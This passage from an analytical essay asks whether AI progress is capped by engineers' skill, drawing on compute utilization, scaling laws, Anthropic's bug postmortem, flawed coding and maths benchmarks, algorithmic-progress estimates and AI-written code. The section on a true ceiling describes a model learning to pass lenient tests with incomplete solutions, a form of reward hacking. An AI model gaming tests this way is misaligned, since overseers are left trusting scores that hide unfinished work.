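Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) compute the prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 42 billion operations per token. If one Nvidia H100 chip processes 10,000 tokens a second, it does 420 trillion useful operations a second. The chip's peak is 989 trillion, so its utilization is about 42%.

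The *Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%. Many real training runs are well below that:

| Training | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|
| Neurograf, models with 0.56 to 3.2 billion weights, on four chips | 48% to 52% |
| EngGPT2, first phase | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| EngGPT2, two later phases | 14% and 8% |
| Beam, steady pretraining | 21% |
| Beam, including restarts and warm-up | 18% |
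| Nvidia's internal clusters, two-week average | about 20% |

The first three rows come from *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models, and *EngGPT2* (2026). Beam, which the company Reflection described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is much larger. It has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The last row comes from *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, who consider 35% to 50% healthy.

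Neurograf's four chips spend little time waiting for each other, while Reflection's thousands have to exchange results constantly, so the comparison doesn't show that Neurograf's team writes better code. According to the *Guide*, this exchange cuts performance by 10% to 15% even with 64 chips, and splitting a model into stages that wait for one another can cut it by another 15% to 25%. But some of the waste is avoidable. On a cluster of 512 chips, a job can run two to three times slower if the scheduling program assigns it to random machines instead of neighbouring ones.

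Engineers can also be unaware of the waste. Pedersen and colleagues found that only about 20% of the work on Nvidia's clusters reported its utilization. One job on 288 chips reported 54%, which made it look like one of the best, but the chips' counters showed 26%. An error about the model's design in the program that counted operations had doubled the reported figure. In another project, the counters showed that efficiency had fallen 2.5-fold.

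Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a team now at 21% could become at most 4.8 times faster by raising it, and about twice as fast in practice. Programmers can gain more by finding a calculation that needs fewer operations, which counts as algorithmic progress and doesn't show up in utilization.

### What half the compute is worth

A scaling law gives an idea of how much worse a model becomes if its code wastes half the compute. A common form is

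L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the model's loss on text it hasn't seen, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. No model's loss can fall below E. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by having too few weights to store all the patterns in the text, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by having seen too little text. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to many training runs, and a and b set how quickly the two added losses shrink as N and D grow.

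Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known fit in 2022, with E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Those values belong to one type of model and one collection of text, but they will do for an illustration. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. A company that can afford 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations could train 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. If its code wastes half of that, it can shrink both the model and the text by a factor of √2:

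| Code | Weights | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.912 |
| Wastes half | 71 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.936 |
| Wastes nine tenths | 32 billion | 0.63 trillion | 2.003 |
| Either, with unlimited compute and text | unlimited | unlimited | 1.690 |

Wasting half the compute raises the loss by 0.024, or a little over 1%. The company can undo this by doubling its compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that takes log₅ 2 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months. With the fourfold growth of the last decade, it takes six months. If better algorithms also count towards the growth, the delay falls to about four months, as calculated at the beginning. Code that wastes nine tenths of the compute causes a delay of about 17 months at fivefold growth.

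A company five months behind in a close race could lose customers to a competitor with the same chips and better engineers. But its models would follow the same path five months later, and the floor of 1.69 is the same for both companies, because slow code doesn't make text less predictable.

The calculation assumes that the code's only flaw is that it is slow. A bug that damages learning could change the constants in the formula or make the loss measure the wrong thing.

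### Small details with large effects

Reinforcement learning offers a well-studied case of coding details affecting how well a system learns. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, both try to stop a program from changing its behaviour too much in one training step, since a large change can ruin what it has already learned. TRPO limits the change directly, which takes a lot of computation. PPO needs less because it uses a method called clipping, which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely in one step. PPO usually scored higher, and researchers attributed this to clipping.

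Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code contained nine further details that the original paper on PPO had barely mentioned or left out. The code rescaled the rewards, for example, chose the starting weights in a special way and sometimes took smaller steps as training went on. TRPO's code had none of this. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms with and without such details on simulated robots that learn to move, training at least 80 robots for each result:

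| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Anyone comparing the published versions (the first and last rows) would have concluded that PPO was the better algorithm. Adding the details to TRPO closes 90% of the gap on the Hopper and about half of it on the Walker, and on the Humanoid it puts TRPO ahead of PPO. A version of PPO without clipping also did better than PPO with clipping but without the details.

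Soon afterwards, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google trained over 250,000 agents to compare more than 50 such choices. They too found that some rarely discussed choices, such as the starting weights, mattered a great deal. Both studies used small networks and simulated robots, so the size of the effect may be very different in a language model.

This is better evidence for the importance of programmers than any figure on utilization, since the details changed how well the robots moved at the end of training. It shows less about whether programmers' skill limits AI, because all the versions learned to some degree, and a final score doesn't show whether a weaker version would have caught up with more training. Engstrom et al. also thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first versions of both algorithms, so even people who specialize in this kind of error make it.

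### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of bugs at a leading AI company. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the company's model Claude had got worse. They were right, and there were three separate causes:

| Bug | Period | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | From 5 August, fixed on 4 September | Worse answers, for 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour |
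| A setting corrupted the choice of tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A compiler fault dropped the most probable token | From late August, rolled back on 4 and 12 September for two models | Answers that were sometimes worse, with no clear pattern |

About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Conversations also tended to stay on the server where they started, so some users got bad answers repeatedly.

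The compiler fault shows how correctness, speed and maintainability can interact. Claude draws each token at random from the more likely options. The program calculated their probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler switched some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then get different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the options. Anthropic's engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

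In August 2025 the engineers fixed the disagreement properly and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse bug. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain combinations of settings this method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually found that the exact method was no longer much slower, and switched to it.

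Anthropic's tests had missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A conventional program with a corrupted step would probably crash or print nonsense, but a language model can pick a wrong word and still reach a sensible answer, which makes bugs harder to find. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

These bugs were in the code that runs the model for customers, so they didn't damage the weights, and Claude recovered once the engineers fixed the code. A similar bug in reinforcement learning could do more lasting harm, because the model learns from its own answers during that training, and faulty answers would affect the weights.

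### Faulty tests and false ceilings

Bad code can also make AI look limited when it isn't. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, most of them since-fixed bugs in public Python projects. A model is given the problem description and the old code, and hidden tests check its solution. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked as if the models were approaching a limit.

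OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains much of that slowdown. The company took the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name its description never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.

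Of the 500 problems, 82 are faulty. If nobody could solve them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. So scores were levelling off towards a limit created by the people who wrote and selected the tests.

The true ceiling was less clear because some models had seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a required setting recalled from the project's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. The tests therefore rewarded memorization, in addition to rejecting good work.

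OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated those, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Human engineers reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. A separate audit, relayed in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the problems can't be solved.

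A model that solved every sound problem and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. The best score was ten points higher, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. This is possible because broken tests can also be too lenient. The human reviewers most often complained of tests that let an incomplete solution pass, which they found in 9.4% of the whole benchmark. Faulty tests can therefore hide progress or exaggerate it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

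Mathematics had the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a corrected version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest section, 12 of the original 50 problems were corrected and seven removed. A model could hardly have scored more than about 62% on the old version of Tier 4 unless it happened to match the answer key's errors, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% would have been out of reach however good the model was.

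Epoch AI's newsletter of 12 June reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog, puts GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the corrections and 72.5% after. Correcting the errors can explain most of that jump, but perhaps not all. If GPT-5.5 solved 72.5% of the 31 problems that were already sound, it should have scored about 45% on the old version. The 35% and 72.5% figures come from different evaluations, which may explain the rest.

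Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, but errors remained in them for a year and a half. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people had not yet checked them all. OpenAI also says better models have made such errors easier to find. This matters for the claim that AI is limited by its programmers' skill, because the skill available for finding mistakes isn't fixed at the level of the people who made them.

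### The case for a true ceiling

A faulty test does more harm when a company uses it for training. Suppose a model learns to program from tests that accept incomplete solutions. Training rewards whatever passes, so an incomplete solution earns the same reward as a complete one and is often easier to find. More compute would make the model better at passing the tests, but wouldn't teach it to write complete solutions. If the company then evaluated it with similar tests, the model's score could approach 100%, and nobody at the company would see a problem.

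This is a ceiling that better hardware can't remove, because the model already does everything the code rewards. Some indirect evidence suggests that this happens. OpenAI found lenient tests in a benchmark that many people had trusted, and companies need far more problems for training than for a benchmark, so they can't check each one as carefully. METR found that models do substantially worse when scoring includes the overall quality of their work, which would also fit. But models might produce untidy work for other reasons, and nobody has shown that lenient tests in training have stopped a leading model from improving.

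A bug that no one can detect would be worse still. Engineers usually find a bug because some result is worse than they expected. If the bug had been there from the start, they would have no better result for comparison and would take the damaged model's performance as normal. Competition helps, because a company whose models fall behind has a reason to search its code, but it doesn't help if every company has the same bug. Companies share compilers, public datasets and standard versions of algorithms, and, as happened with PPO, researchers can use the same code for years without knowing which parts of it matter.

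There can be no direct evidence of a bug that nobody can detect, but the known cases show how long ordinary bugs can survive. A workaround hid a fault in Anthropic's approximate method for months, and FrontierMath's errors lasted longer. People eventually found the fault in each case. It is reasonable to believe that today's training code contains bugs that make models worse, but much harder to believe that one of them sets a firm limit, because models have kept improving so fast.

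A bug could limit a system at a level far below human ability or far above it, so even a permanent bug wouldn't support the prediction that machines level off near the ability of good engineers. The limit that Samuel built into his checkers program, for example, was above his own level of play.

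## Whether software itself improves exponentially

A flaw in training code matters less if people keep replacing that code with better code. The dispute about AI's limits is therefore partly about how fast software improves, which people were arguing about long before language models. Sceptics thought software had nothing comparable to Moore's law for hardware.

### Allen and Kurzweil in 2011

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. They defined the singularity as a tipping point at which ever smarter machines outrun all human capabilities. Allen and Greaves argued that faster chips wouldn't be enough, because somebody would also have to write the software, which would take a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They didn't expect this understanding to grow exponentially, because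 breakthroughs come irregularly and scientists need more specialised knowledge the further they get into a natural system. They called this the "complexity brake".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) goes through Allen and Greaves' argument step by step and finds that its weak point is a lack of measurement. Allen and Greaves say that progress is slow and that there is a long way to go, but they measure neither, so it's hard to tell whether AI would arrive by a particular date.

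Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen had ignored his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer the criticism that "software is stuck in the mud". He argued that the genome's design for the brain compresses to about 25 million bytes, which makes it simpler than many existing programs. He also cited a report to the US president in which better algorithms had sped up a calculation 43,000-fold in 15 years, while better hardware had sped it up only 1,000-fold.

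Allen and Greaves were wrong that the software would require a deep theory of cognition. Nobody needed one to write the few hundred lines of code that train a small language model. But Kurzweil had mainly counted on reverse-engineering the brain, and language models didn't come from that either. The speed of software progress is a separate question, and researchers have measured it.

### Brooks, Wirth and Lanier

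Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic sceptical case in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity even tenfold within a decade. Brooks called the difficulties that come from poor tools, such as a clumsy language or a slow machine, accidental. The essential difficulty is working out exactly what the program should do in every case. If accidental difficulties take up a share a of the work, removing all of them speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − a). The work goes only twice as fast if that share is half, and a tenfold gain requires a share of nine tenths.

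Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, complained in 1995 that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. People now call this Wirth's law, though he credited it to a colleague, Martin Reiser.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar complaint in 2000 in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, calling the problem "a reverse Moore's Law". Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but it had to run overnight to do this.

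Part of the reason is that the work some programs do grows faster than the amount of data they handle. If a program compares every file with every other, 100 times as many files mean 10,000 times as much work, so a computer that is 100 times faster still takes 100 times as long. Lanier also blamed disks whose capacity grew faster than the speed of the connections to them, layers of old code that don't quite fit together, and programmers who save time now by making later changes harder. He admitted that he wasn't being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

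Lanier thought it an open question whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of its nature. He wrote that some of the problems might arise even if non-human agents wrote the code. If they would, better programmers would run into them too. His complaint would then be a reason to expect slow progress, but it wouldn't support the claim that AI is limited by its programmers' skill.

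Kurzweil answered him in Edge's *One Half an Argument* with the example of speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words and took three hours to train. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and took five minutes to train. This is fair evidence that software improved, but the newer program also ran on a much faster computer.

Kurzweil estimated that productivity in software development doubled about every six years. He based this on his own 40 years of experience, in which teams of three or four had come to do in a few months what once took a dozen people a year or more. This growth is exponential but slow, a factor of 3.2 in a decade, which is compatible with Brooks's prediction. Kurzweil thought processors were doubling in price-performance every year, so over 25 years hardware would improve about 34-million-fold and programmers' productivity about 18-fold.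 By Kurzweil's own estimates, Lanier was right that programming hadn't kept up with hardware.

### Where the 43,000-fold figure comes from

Kurzweil cited *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its figure, from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, concerns linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when costs and limits are all proportional to the quantities involved. A company might use it to decide how much each factory should make.

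*Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, a question-and-answer page, quotes the passage in full. Solving one production-planning model would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel split this speed-up of about 43 million times into a factor of 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. The 1988 algorithms would therefore have needed about a month on a 2003 computer.

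He also gave a figure for mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers because a company can't open half a factory. This makes the problem much harder. A later study by Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 on many problems:

| Problem | Period | Gain from algorithms | Per year | Gain from hardware | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
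| Linear, one model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2008 | 30,000 | 1.8 | | |
| Linear, average | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.1 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Mixed-integer, average | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.2 | 20 | 1.2 |

Better algorithms continued to multiply solver speed after 2001, but at a much slower rate. For linear problems, they contributed less than hardware, although hardware progress had also slowed. According to the National Academies' *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012), single-core processor speed doubled about every two years until the early 2000s. In Koch's comparison, hardware speed doubled only about every four and a half years.

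The slowdown in algorithms may be smaller than it looks. Grötschel's first figure describes one model, which may have been an unusually favourable case, while Koch and colleagues averaged over many. They also warn that their averages considerably understate progress, because they couldn't calculate a speed-up for the many problems that the old solvers couldn't finish in a reasonable time.

Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that code is only as good as the engineers who write it. Engineers in 2003 were surely not 43,000 times as competent as those in 1988, but they could keep what had worked before, add new ideas and test the result on the same problems.

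### Uneven progress, and chess on old computers

StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011) quotes the presidential report's claim that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors in many areas, not only linear programming. But the report also said the improvement was hard to quantify in speech recognition, translation and chess.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tested the broader claim in 2021 by tracing 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem, through textbooks and more than 1,000 research papers. About half the families had improved little or not at all. The share that had improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18% for problems with a thousand items to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

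Size matters because a better algorithm often changes how quickly the work grows. Suppose an old method takes n² steps for n items and a new one takes n × log₂ n:

| Items | Old method | New method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps | 10,000 steps | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion steps | 20 million steps | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ steps | 30 billion steps | 33 million |

One invention can thus count as a modest gain or an enormous one. It may also be the last big gain. For instance, mathematicians have proved that any method of sorting a list of n items by comparing them needs, in general, at least roughly n × log₂ n comparisons. This limit comes from the problem itself, so it applies to any programmer, however skilled.

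dw2blog's *Anticipating the singularity* (2008) relays an estimate by Geordie Rose, of the computer company D-Wave, that compares hardware with algorithms more directly. To factor a 75-digit number, the supercomputer Blue Gene/L would take ten years with an algorithm from 1977. An Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would take three years with an algorithm from 2007. By this estimate, thirty years of better algorithms reduced the time needed to factor the number more than using a computer hundreds of millions of times faster would.

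In 2020, the astrophysicist Michael Hippke estimated that a recent version of the chess program Stockfish could match Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC with a 486 processor. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, ran on a supercomputer. Modern chess programs, by Hippke's estimate, need about a hundredth of the compute of older ones to play equally well.

But some of this software progress depended on modern hardware too. Stockfish's developers decide whether to keep a change by having versions of the program play thousands of games on volunteers' computers. A programmer in 1994 with the same ideas would have had no practical way to find out which ones worked.

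Katja Grace compared six fields, including chess, Go, factoring and machine learning, in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In many of them, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. That is well short of Kurzweil's example, but it shows that algorithms were improving too.

### Measuring algorithmic progress in language models

Language models are harder to compare than solvers because a newer model usually also has more weights and more training text. Researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, all on a few standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law like the one used above to price wasted compute, and replaced the number of weights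 N and training tokens D with effective amounts that grow over time:

L = E + A/(N × 2^(t/T_N))ᵃ + B/(D × 2^(t/T_D))ᵇ.

T_N is the time in which better methods double the value of each weight, and T_D is the same for each token. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

If methods doubled the value of a weight every 12 months and of a token every 28 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. That doubling time is Ho and colleagues' median estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried many other versions of the formula and kept those that best predicted results not used in the fit.

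Newer estimates are much higher:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 8.4 months |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, December 2025, catch-up only | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

Under the first estimate, the compute needed for a given result would fall to one-twentieth over three years, compared with less than 1/200,000 under MIRI's highest estimate. Epoch AI's range is so wide that its low end implies no progress.

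Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Ho and colleagues measured prediction error on ordinary text, which mostly misses improvements made after pretraining. Estimates based on what models can do include those improvements, but they also include gains from cleaner or better-chosen training data and from tuning models to popular benchmarks, which is hardly progress.

MIRI's figure is higher still because it measures catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model. Catching up is easier than getting there first because developers know that the result is possible and can often train the new model on the earlier one's answers, a method called distillation. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to train a large model and then 2 units to train a small one that learns from it and becomes equally good. Measured as catch-up, the compute needed has fallen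 50-fold, though the small model wouldn't exist without the first 100 units. Like falling prices, fast catch-up is weak evidence of how quickly the best models improve, so the lower figures are safer for forecasting the frontier.

### Gains that appear only at scale

All these estimates express progress as a rate per year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of it may depend on compute rather than on time. Ho's results imply that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with important innovations removed one at a time, those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Including other innovations described in the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

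Most of the missing gain appears only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel and underlie today's language models. The other was DeepMind's 2022 finding that companies should train smaller models on more text for the same compute.

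A method like this becomes more valuable as compute grows, much as a better sorting method does with longer lists. Suppose the avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) with an old method and C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is compute and the two methods are equally good at C = 1. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. This factor is about 4 at a thousand times the starting compute, 16 at a million times and 63 at a billion times. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the factor grows by about a third each year even if nobody improves the method.

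Their large-scale results are extrapolated from smaller experiments and don't cover recent work on reasoning or training data. This probably explains why they find slow progress in small models while MIRI finds very fast catch-up. But if they're right, measured algorithmic progress would slow down if growth in compute did, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before.

It would also partly vindicate Allen and Greaves, who wrote that major conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted. Two large steps in six years look more like that than like steady exponential growth. The steady growth in the measurements would then come largely from hardware budgets. Both steps still came from human researchers, and together they contributed far more than a long list of smaller refinements.

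### Reliability and ease of change

For solvers, chess programs and training runs, people can state exactly what a better result is, such as the same answer in less time or a lower loss for the same compute, and test one version against another. Brooks and Lanier were mostly concerned with reliability and with how easily people can change a program. Nobody has a comparable record of exponential improvement for either, partly because nobody has teams of the same size rebuild the same large program every few years and counts the hours and errors.

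The best-known long-term data on software project outcomes come from surveys by the Standish Group, a consultancy. It classed 16% of projects as successful in 1994 and 31% in 2020, while the share that failed outright fell from 31% to 19%. The odds of success therefore rose 2.3-fold in 26 years, or a little over 3% a year. The data are poor evidence even for this slow improvement, because Standish changed its definition of success. Critics have also pointed out that the original definition compared projects with their own forecasts, so a company could improve its score by promising less. Still, the data don't fit Lanier's claim, quoted in FoAM's *Gordian Software*, that failures and cost overruns in large projects were "increasing precipitously".

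Software can be very reliable if somebody pays for it. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil pointed to automated landing systems and said he knew of no aircraft that had crashed because of one. The American space shuttle's flight software is better documented. In 1996, the journalist Charles Fishman reported that its last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had contained one known error each, while commercial programs of that complexity would have had about 5,000. But maintaining it took 260 people and $35 million a year, and every change went through long written specifications and reviews. The team made the software reliable through labour that also made it harder to change, whereas each new version of the solvers reduced the computing time needed for the next calculation.

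The shuttle's programmers found nearly all of their own mistakes by checking each other's work and recording how every error had got through. They didn't need more skilled programmers to do it. This also counts against a sceptical argument from the software-testing site Satisfice, that a program able to take over from people would need an even more skilled program to debug it, which would need another, and so on without end.

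Lanier had a point about everyday speed. He complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had 15 years before, and Kurzweil invited him to go back and try an old one. The programmer Dan Luu did roughly that in 2017, filming a range of machines with a high-speed camera. An Apple IIe from 1983 displayed a typed letter after about 30 milliseconds, while many computers of the 2010s took 100 to 200. Not every old machine was fast, though, and a Symbolics workstation from 1986 took 300. Kurzweil attributes such delays to users preferring more features to a faster response, and he's probably right. If so, better hardware makes computers respond faster only when someone makes speed a goal.

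Code that is hard to change may also limit future efficiency gains. Leiserson and colleagues, who made matrix multiplication 60,000 times faster, expect further gains to require simultaneous changes to software, algorithms and hardware, now that chips improve more slowly. They think this will be easiest inside very large components, typically with more than a million lines of code, because engineers can change many parts together there.

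Learned systems avoid some of the problems of traditional software. Lanier wrote that software "breaks before it bends", but Claude often recovered from the wrong words that Anthropic's bugs inserted. However, engineers can't fix a mistake in a model's weights the way they would fix a faulty line of code. They usually have to train the model further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. Reliability also seems to lag behind ability, since OpenAI's agents got much better at hard jobs during 2026 but still failed a fair number of easy ones.

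## When AI systems write the code

AI agents now write much of the code that trains their successors. People built these agents, so programmers' skill could still limit AI indirectly, but only until a model writes better code than its engineers could. A model might do this, since Samuel's program played checkers better than he did and Claude outpaced a specialist on parts of a proof.

### How much code AI writes

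Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By April 2025 he put the share above 30%. Gentic.news reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared programs in May 2026. According to The Decoder, the share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025. Anthropic's leadership puts Claude's share above 90% if scripts and experimental code count too. These are the companies' own figures, and both sell coding tools.

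A person can decide exactly what a program should do without writing any of its code, so a model can write a high share of the code without doing what Brooks considered the essential part of the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, their median estimate was that its model Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. The company thinks the real figure is a bit lower.

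METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) asked how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code, since they also have to plan experiments and interpret results. If research output is proportional to √(code × other work), and researchers keep splitting their time equally between the two, eight times as much code yields √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

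A reader replying to Kwa says the extra code could be worth much less, because agents let a team test more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found something similar outside the AI companies, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures describe the same programmers, they produced 2.8 times as much code but only 1.3 times as many releases. That would fit a model in which coding accounts for about a quarter of the work. In that model, eight times as much code would yield only about 1.7 times as much research.

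### Code that beats the experts'

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the same principle as Ashby's chess player, with language models supplying the variations. An engineer provides a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the first program, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further suggestions. DeepMind reported these gains:

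| Task | Gain over the previous best code |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Frees 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster, which shortens training by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a widely used routine in Transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |

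Specialists had already worked hard on all four, so this is good evidence that AI can write better code than experts when software can score the result. But the effect on overall progress was small. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1% saving in training time means reaching any given level of effective compute about a day and a half sooner.

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, according to gentic.news. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original program four times as fast.

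An increase from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a doubling every 2.7 months. But the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original program is, as it did when Leiserson and colleagues made matrix multiplication 60,000 times faster. Engineers have already tuned the code for large training runs, so there is much less room for such gains unless somebody finds a method that needs less arithmetic. The test also doesn't show that Mythos Preview would outperform experts who had a few weeks.

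### Uneven results at OpenAI

Outside tests like these, agents are much less reliable. OpenAI reports how often its agents complete research tasks on their own for each kind of work. The table adds two rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian news site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
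| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at building things that other systems depend on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar pattern across broader categories, with rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Such mistakes can be hard to find in code that runs models for users, as the bugs at Anthropic showed.

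The 29% for training environments matters most for whether AI can improve itself, because models learn from the tasks and scoring programs in these environments. People therefore still have to check this code, where a mistake such as a lenient test could put a true limit on what a model can learn.

People also still supply most of the ideas. iXBT reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all of them, though models helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff generally thought they were better than AI at choosing research directions, but one pretraining researcher doubted that this would last.

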